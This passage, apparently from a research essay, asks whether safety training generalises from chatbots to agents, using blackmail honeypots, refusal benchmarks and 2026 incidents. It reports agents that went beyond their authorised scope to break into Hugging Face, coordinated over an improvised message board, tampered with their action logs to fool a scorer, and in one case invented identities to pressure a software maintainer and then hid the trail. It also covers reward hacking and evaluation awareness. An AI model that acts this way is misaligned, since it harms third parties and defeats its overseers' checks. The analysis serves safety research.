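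Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on 14 million tokens of fiction unrelated to blackmail, which significantly reduced misaligned behaviour on the honeypots. A much larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Both figures are for models that had only brief, general chat training afterwards, so they are not comparable with Sonnet 4's 22%. The researchers expected further gains from more documents, but a model that blackmails in 19% of runs still needs other safety training.

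Some of the stories showed characters setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a hard conversation, and described what the characters thought and felt. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour on the honeypots by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure why. The psychological content may matter, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs may work just as well.

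Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, so they do not seem to have merely learned to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the Claude character. This leaves some room for the worry that a model can know how a good AI behaves without fully becoming one.

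*Model Spec Midtraining*, another Anthropic project from May 2026, also teaches models their specification (the written account of how they should behave) before alignment training. Anthropic reports that this improves how the models generalise from the later training. The finding is consistent with the results on constitution documents, but it is not an independent check on them because it comes from the same company.

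### Tools that the model never used

The experiment closest to the original coverage reading changed the environments Anthropic used for reinforcement learning. These had mostly consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers added tool descriptions to some of them and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering those requests.

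Models trained on a mixture that included these altered environments improved faster on the honeypots. The researchers describe the gain as "small but significant" in the detailed results but as substantial in the introduction. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the effect of each is unknown. Still, it makes sense that the mere presence of tools in training would help. In the study by Rodríguez and colleagues, the presence of tools was enough to make models refuse less, and a model trained to decline requests when tools are present may be less affected by them.

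Companies are rapidly expanding and varying the environments in which they train models to complete tasks, so Kutasov and colleagues argue that a standard set of safety data may not keep working as well as it did. They recommend varying the safety data too. The problem they describe is close to the "mismatched generalization" discussed in the previous section.

### Whether the gains survive further training

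To check whether later training would undo the repair, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku. One had only general training on chat and agentic tasks, and the other three had first been trained on documents about the constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents persisted, and the models continued to improve.

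However, the researchers ran this training only on environments aimed at harmlessness, which they expected to be the most likely to reduce misalignment. The result is good evidence that Anthropic's safety training was not accidentally rewarding blackmail. It says much less about the effect of training for capability, and therefore about the worry that becoming a better agent erodes alignment. (The released models, which also go through capability training, provide some reassurance, since Opus 4.5 reached 0% on the honeypots.)

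OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a tougher test of a related method. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose an aligned action, and a second copy on the same number in which AIs chose a misaligned action. A third copy got no such documents. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

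On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order, and the one trained on documents about aligned AIs did best. The difference shrank as the tests became less like the documents. On agentic tests, which checked for behavior such as secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies had about the same average score. On the chat tests, both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the third, even the one whose documents were about misaligned AIs. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may have made the topic more prominent for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

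This counts against a general claim that training a model on documents about good AIs makes it a safe agent, but it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results. Most of Anthropic's documents explained a character and its principles, while OpenAI's described AIs making choices in particular scenarios. Anthropic also tested its models after light chat training or after training for harmlessness. The test the two projects had most clearly in common was an adapted version of the blackmail scenario. On it, OpenAI's copy trained on documents about aligned AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs, and both behaved better than the copy trained on neither. Training a model on constitution documents and then only on capabilities would help show whether the content of the documents or the later training explains the difference.

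OpenAI's experiment also provides some evidence on the strong claim, because it trained for capability without any safety training to compensate. Growing skill in mathematics and coding did not generally make the models less aligned, and their scores improved on every chat test except blackmail. That exception matters because blackmail is closer to what Soares fears than most of the other tests. OpenAI also didn't check whether the models were simply getting better at noticing tests.

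### Training agents to refuse harmful requests

For openly harmful requests, demonstrations seem to work much better than they did against blackmail. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a data set of nearly 19,000 examples for agents. They started from 240 sequences of abstract actions, such as searching the web and then managing files, that could be part of something harmful. They supplied simulated tools for each action, then had a model write harmful requests that needed those tools and harmless requests that followed the same sequences. A model trained on both could not learn to refuse based only on which tools a task required. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals, and a model from Mistral demonstrated the harmless tasks.

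They fine-tuned three small open models on the data and tested them on AgentHarm, the benchmark of malicious tasks and harmless counterparts. These are the results before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Average score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% → 80% | 0% → 3% | 69% → 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% → 86% | 0% → 6% | 53% → 64% |
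| Functionary Small | 53% → 89% | 1% → 13% | 46% → 54% |

The models became much safer and remained useful, and two of them became better at harmless tasks. When Zhang and colleagues left the harmful examples out of the training data, Qwen2.5 lost most of its safety gain, so general practice with tools had not taught the model to refuse. Instructions could not replace training either. Before training, Ministral refused almost nothing even when a prompt told it to decline harmful requests. After training, the same prompt raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 80% to 89%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 18%.

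AgentAlign is the clearest support in this section for the original coverage reading. Models that had carried out most harmful tasks refused most of them after training on harmful tasks for agents. But AgentHarm and the training data both consist of plainly malicious requests that take several steps with simulated tools. Different people wrote the two sets, so the models did more than memorise, but the result doesn't show that they would refuse in a very different setting or under a jailbreak. It also doesn't show that agentic data were necessary, since 80 written refusals substantially reduced harmful tool calls in three models in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues.

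The two kinds of failure may need different training. To refuse an openly malicious request, a model mainly has to recognise it and stop, which examples can teach. When an agent could use harmful means, it has to notice the problem in its own plan, often when the plan serves a respectable goal. An example that shows only the right action may not teach it what to look for.

### Refusals in released models

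Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show clear progress in handling harmful requests. In one set of tests, models working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received 49 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate ones, some on sensitive subjects such as testing a website for weaknesses. In another, they received 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer. The figures for Opus 4.1 come from the Opus 4.5 system card, and the rest come from the Opus 4.6 card.

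| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Same, with extra safety instructions | Legitimate coding requests completed | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 48% | 84% | 94% | 67% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| Opus 4.5 | 78% | 97% | 93% | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 83% | over 99% | 92% | 88% |

The Opus models improved considerably while still completing over 90% of the legitimate requests, so they were not just refusing more requests overall. Anthropic uses the extra instructions in the real product, so that column is the best guide to what users would see. Small differences in the last column mean little. Haiku 4.5 scored 72% on the computer tasks in the earlier card and 78% in the later one, which counted runs with and without extended reasoning.

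These tests compare models with one another, not agents with chatbots, so they can't show directly how much of the chat-to-agent gap has closed. Scores also depend heavily on the test. Opus 4.1 refused 96% of a different set of 150 malicious coding requests, twice its refusal rate in Claude Code. Scores have not risen with every release, either. According to Anthropic's *claude fable 5*, the newer Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

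A perfect score can also reflect an easy test. Anthropic checks whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, such as web pages. When Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning to control a computer, it resisted every attack, even when the attacker had 200 attempts at each goal. Anthropic and an outside company, Gray Swan, then developed a stronger attacker. Against the same model, it achieved 79% of its goals at least once in 200 attempts. The new attacks were designed against Claude in a simplified setting, so real attackers would probably do less well. Still, the first test alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

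Evidence from outside Anthropic is patchier. Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls far more often than the other five models in *Mind the GAP*, though that could reflect many differences between the companies. xAI's scores on AgentHarm showed no steady trend across its 2025 releases. AgentAlign broadly supports the idea that training on safety data can make agents safer, but it studied much smaller models and a different kind of failure.

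Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Their honeypots cover only a few scenarios, and the researchers can't rule out that Opus 4.5 would cause harm in others. They worked mostly with Sonnet-size and Haiku-size models, have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and warn that other companies may get different results.

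The question about scale matters most for a sharp left turn. The coverage reading predicts success at current levels of capability, but Soares also expects alignment metrics to improve before the turn. The repairs are therefore evidence against the more pessimistic versions of the weak claim, which hold that safety training cannot carry over to new settings, but we can infer little from them about the strong claim.

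The repairs did not prevent other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six companies for other kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, an AI working at a fictional AI company objects to an experiment it is supposed to run. None of the five Claude models tested secretly sabotaged the experiment, but all five sometimes interfered without permission and told the team afterwards, from 2 of 20 runs for Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 interfered in 8 of 20 runs, even though it had scored 0% on the honeypots and no longer blackmailed anyone in the tests.

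## What agents still got wrong in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in their own hacking tests had also acted against real organisations and people. By then, Anthropic had largely rid its models of the blackmail seen in the 2025 honeypots, and its newer models, when acting as agents, refused harmful requests more often than its older ones had. The new failures could be the old chat-to-agent gap, a new gap of the same kind, or a different problem.

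The evaluators wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so they switched off the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous cyber work in released products. But as far as investigators could tell, none of the models at OpenAI or Anthropic was a "helpful-only" version, one without the usual training to refuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

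METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness specified in the task didn't offer a way in. They looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service meant for installing software. Roughly 1,200 agents came to use it this way.

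Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned them a pass. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get past one. They built easier versions of their targets, tampered with the records of their own actions and looked for information about the scorer. That search led them to attack Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, and they reached production systems and copied private code.

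OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were more focused on the scorer, since many were already sure that their task had no solution. On either account, they were aiming for a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The agents often recognized that their actions were unauthorized. One wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. One agent decided to stay out because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real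 researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

These counts are rough. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they worry that this made their account too charitable.

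### Other tests that reached real targets

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

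| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached production data at a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
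| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had good reason to think that nothing they touched was real. That is true of much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly. Anthropic writes that the models that recognised a real system and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge. In Anthropic's more detailed account, however, Opus 4.7 kept going in all four runs but reasoned this way in only two.

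AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access for a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models in late July. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

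Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The gap between the two models may be smaller than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had created.

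### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it acted more safely than Sol when users made harmful requests of it as an agent, and that it was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace settings. In one OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, contrasts that result with outside tests in which Astra invented identities and attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers.

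According to Socket, OpenAI's system card describes these outside tests. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Astra's attempts resembled what Mythos 5 had tried on a real maintainer in AISI's runs. Astra's attacks were only simulated, but a score of 0% in one test of scope doesn't guarantee that a model will show restraint in another.

### Why refusal training had little to offer

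In the attacks on real targets, the agents exceeded the scope of a legitimate task, and some also used harmful means. None of these attacks was misuse, because no user asked an agent to attack Hugging Face or deceive a volunteer programmer.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gave it little guidance, because the task itself was to hack something and a model that refused would have failed the test. Whether the agent's behaviour was acceptable depended on whose computer it attacked, and the agent had to keep track of that for hours or days while its plans changed. A developer could raise refusals of malicious requests to 100% without changing how well the agent did this.

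One feature of the old gap recurs. Cartagena and Teixeira's agents could state a rule and break it in the same run, and the Hugging Face agents did the same on a far larger scale. But the Hugging Face agents considered the rule in their reasoning before acting and found a justification for going ahead, whereas the earlier split was between a written reply and a tool call.

### What safety training had left out

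On the coverage reading, the failures came from situations that safety training hadn't prepared the models for, such as very long tasks, broken tests and messages from other agents. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, calling the incident an outlier that arose because impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers happened to coincide.

Some details strongly support this. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a workable task mostly had no reason to look for the board.

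Ordinary instructions also seem to make a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid social engineering, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Models can evidently stay within limits when instructed to, but they don't reliably set those limits for themselves.

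Willison (2026) goes further in blaming the tests. In *Incident Report*, a blog post on the AISI case, he writes that it was the institute that "accidentally attacked other companies". The institute does seem responsible, since it connected the agents to the internet and removed the filters, but this doesn't explain why an agent with that freedom chose to deceive someone.

Faulty tests also don't explain everything the agents did. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but in other runs it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went outside the challenge. The Hugging Face agents didn't need to be told where the boundary was, since they wrote it down themselves. A supporter of the coverage reading could reply that Kutasov and colleagues found the same thing with blackmail, where models knew the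 objection and called the situation a grey area, and that training on good ethical reasoning fixed the problem. Such training may work here too, but their honeypots were short scenarios, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts through days of work on an impossible task.

### What training had rewarded

The bigger problem for a simple coverage explanation is that OpenAI's training had not just neglected this behaviour. It had sometimes rewarded it.

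OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found many cases of agents getting around obstacles by illegitimate means. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing, and cheating in general, became more common during one of the training runs.

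The message board had a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work using an official collaboration tool. It believes they generalised from this to improvised channels, which agents had been using in training since May. Serious cases, such as agents passing one another data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply during training. Like the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the right, the models learned a useful skill, working with other agents, and applied it competently where their developers didn't want it. METR saw agents sacrifice their own chance of passing so that others could learn something about the scorer.

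Anthropic, by contrast, had blamed its Claude 4 models' blackmail mainly on gaps in the safety data. Each account could be right about its own case. But if rewards produced the behaviour, adding safety data without changing the rewards would train the model against the behaviour while still reinforcing it. OpenAI plans to change both the data and the rewards. It is adding material on unauthorised access and harm to third parties to pre-training, and extending the use of reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning.

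Correcting the rewards may be difficult. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training it can't easily ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. It also often wants agents to find shortcuts, so resourcefulness is hard to distinguish from cheating.

These findings also make it less reassuring that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B showed almost no misalignment beyond cheating. The Hugging Face agents may not have had any wider malice either, but they were capable enough that cheating alone involved breaking into another company.

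### Whether new capabilities exposed new failures

If these failures are an early sign of a sharp left turn, the summer's events are what we would expect. Developers fixed models' tendency to blackmail and improved their refusals. Then models that could work for days, find unknown software flaws and organise themselves in groups of hundreds failed in ways that weaker models couldn't have. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

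Part of this pattern appears in OpenAI's data from a single set of tests, where agents were more likely to join the message board when they could do more reasoning on their task. METR adds that together the agents achieved things that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

This is good evidence that greater capability makes the same flaw more harmful, but weaker evidence that alignment gets worse as capability grows. OpenAI notes that all current frontier models engage in reward hacking and that it described the problem a decade ago. Earlier models may have been just as willing to break into a company for a better score but not known how. OpenAI also describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not a giant leap in size. We can't tell from its greater share in the attack whether it was the more willing of the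 two, because we don't know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

Comparisons between models are mildly encouraging. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic considers this hopeful but warns against concluding much from it, because the models faced different situations. Astra also did far better than Sol in OpenAI's test of scope, although the outside tests make that result harder to trust.

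The rise in out-of-bounds probing during OpenAI's training comes closer to the strong claim than anything in the earlier experiments, because it was observed in one model throughout training. It also fits the LessWrong reviewer's proposed mechanism, in which training improves the agent without preserving its goals. But OpenAI hasn't shown that the model reliably stayed within bounds at the start, so there may have been no alignment for capability to break. The probing also earned rewards, so we would expect it to increase even if the model's general intelligence did not. Such behaviour would be clearer evidence if it increased even though training penalised it.

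### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a good score misleading, because the score mixes the model's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour in tests it takes for real work:

measured failure rate = (share of tests recognised × failure rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × failure rate when not recognised)

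Suppose, with invented figures, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of its tests, its measured failure rate is 5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, although it would behave no better in real use.

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. An average over all runs can therefore hide two very different rates. The comparison doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the difference, because a model might also call a scenario a test for reasons connected with what it was about to do.

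More recent models seem to think a lot about their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the section on alignment. It clarified which tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to read the good results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

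Researchers can count such reasoning only when a model writes it down. The Hugging Face agents openly planned in their written reasoning how to deceive the scorer, apparently without considering that the scorer might read it. METR suspects that they had learned not to worry about this because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning. A model that stopped writing such thoughts down would look less aware of being tested, even if its awareness had not changed.

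The 2026 incidents also show the opposite effect, where a model behaves worse because it believes a situation is artificial. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after persuading itself that the internet was simulated. AISI can't yet say how far its agents believed the people they were deceiving were real. A model may therefore behave either worse or better in a test than it would in a situation it believed was real. If Astra recognised the outside simulations as artificial, its attacks there may be a poor guide to how it would treat real maintainers. If it recognised OpenAI's test of authorised scope, the 0% result could be too low. Correcting for this would require knowing how often Astra recognised each test and how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one.

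## Observations that would tell the two readings apart

Supporters of both readings can explain the gap, the repairs and the new failures of 2026. By Bayes' rule, a result favors one reading only if it is more likely under that reading than under the other, so each side should say in advance how likely it thinks a given result is.

### How far the same facts move each claim

Suppose someone gives the weak claim a 50% chance of being true (all probabilities here are invented). They think a chat-to-agent gap had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Learning of the gap multiplies their odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, from 1 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. They then learn of a broad repair, meaning safety training that also improves behaviour in settings it never covered. They gave that a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so their odds fall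 to about 0.56, a probability of 36%.

The same two facts do much less to the strong claim.

| | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% |
| Probability of the gap if the claim is true, and if false | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| After seeing the gap | 60% | 32.5% |
| Probability of a broad repair if the claim is true, and if false | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| After seeing the repair | 36% | 29.7% |

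The weak claim falls 14 points, but the strong claim barely changes because Soares expects alignment to look good before the turn.

The two columns are separate illustrations, and one person couldn't consistently hold both, because the first implies a 75% chance of seeing the gap and the second implies 83%. The right-hand column also assumes Soares's view of how much we can learn from early successes. Someone who believes the strong claim mainly because they believe the weak one should become less confident in both after a broad repair.

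### Seven tests

The coverage reading makes clear predictions only if it assumes that training on good, varied safety data carries over to new settings. In the table, the reading includes that assumption.

| What to measure | Early-sign reading predicts | Coverage reading predicts | Who could run it | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap when models first get a new kind of tool or autonomy, before safety data for it exists | Stays large or grows with each generation | Shrinks as earlier safety training becomes more varied | Developers, or outside evaluators with early access | Models may be too clumsy with the new tool to do harm |
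| Safety data needed to bring failures below a fixed rate | Rises with capability | Stays level or falls | Developers, or outsiders using open models of several sizes | Differences in the quality of the data |
| Failures on held-out tests after a repair | Fall much less than on familiar tests | Fall about as much | Anyone who can train the model, with tests chosen by someone else | Hidden similarity between the tests and the training data |
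| Failures before and after more outcome-based reinforcement learning | Rise even when the rewards don't favour harm | Rise only when the rewards favour harm | Mainly developers | Rewards that favour harm by mistake |
| How often models recognise a harm and proceed | Rises with capability | Falls once training covers such conflicts | Outside researchers | Capable models are better at judging their actions afterwards |
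| Whether failures serve a consistent goal | Increasingly, in more capable models | Mostly scattered, or explained by habits from training | Outside researchers | Scenarios chosen because they produced striking failures |
| Safety and capability transfer after matched training | Safety transfers less well | Both transfer about equally | Academic groups with small open models | No agreed meaning of "matched" |

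Evaluation awareness could distort any of these results.

### First use of a new tool

A gap between chat and agent safety is most informative when a kind of tool is new. Once developers have collected safety data for that tool, a small gap may show only that they did so. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that current safety training assumes good behaviour will carry over to real situations and will persist when a model is given a scaffold, the software and tools that make it an agent. The paper notes that nobody knows how large the difference between chatbots and agents is for different amounts of training.

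An evaluator could measure the gap between chat and agent safety in the first weeks of a new tool, then repeat the measurement with the next tool and the next generation of models. Each time, the evaluator could compare the gap with how well the models' skills carried over.

The closest published work tests successive models from the same families on one fixed set of tasks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, which has 40 scenarios. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify and the agent can edit the records. The version with 2026 models compares nine of them with their predecessors. Misconduct rates fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were rises, from 40% to 63% between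 Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 and from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

Those two rises are evidence against the view that safety improves automatically with each release. They also fit the early-sign reading, but the companies changed their training between versions, so the rises may have had nothing to do with capability. Claude Opus had almost no violations in either generation. The tools were also not new to any of the models.

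The choice of setting can also greatly change the measured failure rate. In two nearly identical scenarios, an agent checked experimental data against a statistical threshold and wrote a report. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. An evaluator who tested one generation on the grant renewal and the next on the journal submission would appear to find a large decline in safety. A useful series needs many settings, chosen before anyone sees the results.

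### The cost of each repair

If alignment lags further behind as models improve, more capable models should need more safety data to reach the same standard. To check, researchers could take several sizes of model from one family, train each on increasing amounts of the same safety data, and record how much each model needs to bring its failure rate below, say, 1% on tests unlike that data.

Researchers would also need to teach the models some unrelated skill in the same way. Larger models often learn more from each example, so needing fewer examples to learn safe behaviour might just reflect faster learning in general. If the number of examples needed fell more slowly for safety than for the unrelated skill, that would favour the weak claim, even though it fell for both.

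Data quality is harder to hold constant, and it mattered a great deal in Kutasov and colleagues' advice data. More capable models can write better training data, so a developer who creates new data for each model generation will be measuring changes in both model capability and data quality.

The coverage reading also has a weakness, because after any failure someone can say that the safety data must have missed that situation. *Coverage driven alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests borrowing the systematic methods that engineers use to measure which situations they have covered when verifying self-driving cars. If developers recorded which situations their safety training covered, they could tell whether a failure happened in a situation that training had missed or in one it had covered. Repeated failures in covered situations would be evidence against the coverage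 reading.

### Choosing a held-out test

The imitation honeypots at Anthropic showed why a repair needs a held-out test. It is hard to decide how different that test should be, because one that is too similar rewards memorisation and one that is too different may measure another problem.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sets out a sensible rule for this. The test should probe the same mechanism as the training but use different material. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, count as different mechanisms, so a repair for one shouldn't have to fix the other. The material can differ in three ways:

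- New scenarios, such as games from the same collection that the researchers had set aside.
- A new domain, meaning a different data set that tests for the same failure.
- A new format, such as tool use instead of conversation.

The researchers add open-ended audits, in which another model invents new situations. The change of format is the most relevant here, because the format also changes when a chatbot becomes an agent. Anthropic reports one encouraging result of this type from *Model Spec Midtraining*. Once a model had learned its specification, fine-tuning it on simple single-exchange conversations could improve its behaviour in complex agentic settings.

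The same project includes a small experiment on what determines how training generalises. Researchers taught copies of a model two different specifications, then fine-tuned them on identical data about cheese preferences. Each copy then expressed new preferences about subjects such as art and transport that matched its own specification. This is a harmless version of Soares's free parameter, since the same examples were compatible with two sets of values. But the developers set the parameter themselves, which is more control than Soares's argument would suggest they have.

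Other researchers are building tests along these lines. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models generalise deep values or shallow preferences, and *SIGMA* (2026), a method for generalising alignment from a model specification, includes AgentHarm and the agentic misalignment scenarios among its tests. AgentHarm and the misalignment scenarios are public, so a newer model may have learned about them in training. To get round a similar problem in automated research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes testing different training methods on problems solved after a model's training data ends, using older models if necessary to have enough such problems.

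A repair that passed every test of this kind would be strong evidence against the weak claim. It would be weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because the rule keeps the mechanism the same by design. A model that no longer resorted to blackmail in any format might still fail in a way that nobody had thought to test.

### Safety under further training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Benjamin Plaut, UC Berkeley, 2026) offers some of the best evidence that safety can last. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose, and a careless agent guesses the dose. Separate models score each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

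Plaut trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first to be safer and then to be more helpful. He used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of responses and trains it towards the better one. He then measured how much of the safety gain was left:

safety persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

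In an example with invented scores, helpfulness training alone gives 1.0, safety training alone gives 2.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training gives 2.26. Persistence is then (2.26 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0), or 84%. The actual average was also 84%. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training.

Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what the early-sign reading predicts. But the models that went through both stages were also less helpful than those trained only for helpfulness, and across all the training runs safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions. The models may have retained a reluctance to act more than good judgement about when to act. Plaut also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was weak, which would explain both numbers.

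Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to use a search tool and found that the safety of their search queries fell by up to 68.6%. Plaut describes the group's work as showing that two simple attacks can override the guardrails, so ordinary users might see a smaller drop. Inside the models, search behaviour moved steadily towards the harmful end of a direction that controls query safety. When the researchers penalised this movement during training, the models became as safe as before and answered just as accurately.

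Yang and colleagues compared models before and after they learned a skill, so their result is closer to the strong claim than most of the evidence on agents. It also shows that developers might prevent the damage, at least in this case, by adding one term to the reward. That presumably would not be enough to prevent a sharp left turn.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) suggests why safety sometimes survives. In on-policy RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so RL can strengthen only behaviour the model already produces. Safety training makes harmful attempts rare, which leaves little harmful behaviour to strengthen. The researchers compared models with and without safety training and concluded that this protection came from the safety training rather than from the models' size. Whether safety training helped or hurt overall depended on the design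 of the environment.

That protection may weaken as companies scale up training. If a model makes a harmful attempt with probability p each time, the chance of at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

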